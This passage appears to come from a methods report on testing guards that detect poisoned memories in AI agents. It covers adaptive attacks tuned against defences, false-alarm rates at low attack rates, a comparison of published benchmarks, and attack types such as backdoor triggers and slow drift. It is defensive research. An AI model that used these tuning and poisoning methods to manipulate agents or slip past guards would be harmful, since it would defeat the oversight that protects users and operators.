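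Grouping by document may still not be enough if many documents share a writer or a template. The researchers should use several writers and models, and keep all the texts from some of them out of the training data. When they calculate uncertainty by resampling, they should draw whole documents, or whole writers, instead of single checks. (Resampling doesn't help when a guard flags nothing, because every new sample also contains zero flags.)

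### An attacker who adapts to the guard

A fixed set of documents shows how a guard performs against an attacker who ignores it, but a careful attacker would try out drafts on the guard first. The test should cover both attackers and report the results separately.

Das and colleagues automate this kind of tuning. In each round, a language model proposes eight variants of an attack, the agent runs with each one, and another model provides feedback. The search lasts up to 40 rounds, and the researchers repeat it for each combination of topic, memory type and defence. They then measure the best attack on four new cases, so success on the practice case alone doesn't count.

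One defence cut each memory entry to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length of successful attacks in a small sample. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple list of memories, the tuned attack still succeeded in 85% of tests, the same rate as without the defence. In Yang and colleagues' study, tuning the attack to the memory system raised the share of later tasks in which harm occurred by 2 to 31 percentage points in all five systems.

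A system can look safer than it is if the attacks weren't tuned on it. Attacks tuned on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 85% of tests on that model with Mem0, and in none on GPT-5. GPT-5 may be more resistant, or the attacks may have failed because they were tuned on a different model. Das and colleagues didn't tune attacks on GPT-5 because of the cost.

The fixed set is more informative for explaining a zero, though, because tuning selects documents that the guard misses. Tuning would lower the detection rate even if ordinary false policies carried a clear signal. The difference between the detection rates on the fixed and tuned sets shows how easily an attacker can remove that signal. Researchers could report both the detection rate and the harm rate after, say, 0, 10 and 100 attempts against the guard, since a document that gets through but no longer influences the agent isn't a successful attack.

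### When almost every memory is harmless

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless items, but a real store contains far fewer attacks. Consider a guard with 73% recall and a 10% false positive rate, about what ExpGuard achieved on sleeper-memory attacks. If $r$ is the share of memories that are poisoned, the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.73\,r}{0.73\,r + 0.10\,(1-r)}.$$

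| Poisoned memories | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |

If one in 1,000 memories were poisoned, a store of 100,000 would contain 100 poisoned memories. The guard would catch 73 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms. For half of its alarms to be real, the guard would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%, and confirming that rate would require testing it on about 4,100 harmless documents with no false alarms.

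The attack rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and Microsoft's count of attempts doesn't show what share of memories is poisoned. The test doesn't have to match that rate, which would need almost 300,000 harmless documents for 299 attacks. Researchers can measure recall and false positives on a balanced set and then calculate the result for any attack rate, provided the harmless documents resemble what the company stores.

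### What existing tests measure

No study in the table below covers the whole procedure:

| Study | Stages measured | Harmless memory | Tuned attacks | Guards or defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues, January 2026 | Injection and harm | Six genuine records before the attack | No | Two filters based on trust scores |
| Das and colleagues, May 2026 | Harm | Up to 100 sessions after planting | Yes, against each defence | Four restrictions on memory or tools, no guard model |
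| Leong, May 2026, revised in October | Storage, recall and harm | Two sessions after planting | No | Six defences, including two small guards at retrieval |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Storage, retrieval and harm | About 48 conversations before planting, in one part of the test | Yes, to each memory system | None |

MemoryDojo is the best starting point for following a planted text through an agent's memory, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* is the best one for tuned attacks. Leong's test comes closest to checking guards in a running agent, but its document store held only three documents, two of them malicious, and most searches returned all three. In a company's store, the planted text would have to outrank many more documents to be retrieved.

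All four studies also use attacks meant to cause a visible action or substitution, such as forwarding data or swapping one patient's records for another's, so a false policy about the contents of a report would be a new kind of case.

In another study, two researchers followed 2,614 simulated attack trajectories of agents with memory. One of them, at the University of Regina, describes the work in an article republished by Stuff. They tested four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Evaluations of single steps could miss backdoor triggers and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before they finally developed. The article gives no detection rates, but its findings are a reason to measure behaviour at several points instead of only at the end.

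The OWASP tool's 55-item test is much narrower. According to Help Net Security, each item goes to a guard with no earlier state. The tool's recall was 92.5%, so its rules catch most of the patterns its developers wrote them for. This makes the test useful for checking that a software update hasn't broken anything. The three misses were two access keys slightly longer than the rules cover and one entry just under the size limit. Testing without earlier state made the tool look slightly worse, because in normal use a second check would have detected that the large entry had suddenly grown.

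The 92.5% recall is based on 40 attacks, so its 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 97%. It isn't comparable with a detection rate per harmful case, because the test has no agent that rewrites an attack before storing it, no later session and no measure of harm. The developers hand-picked the attacks and haven't yet tested the tool against people who know its rules, although they plan to.
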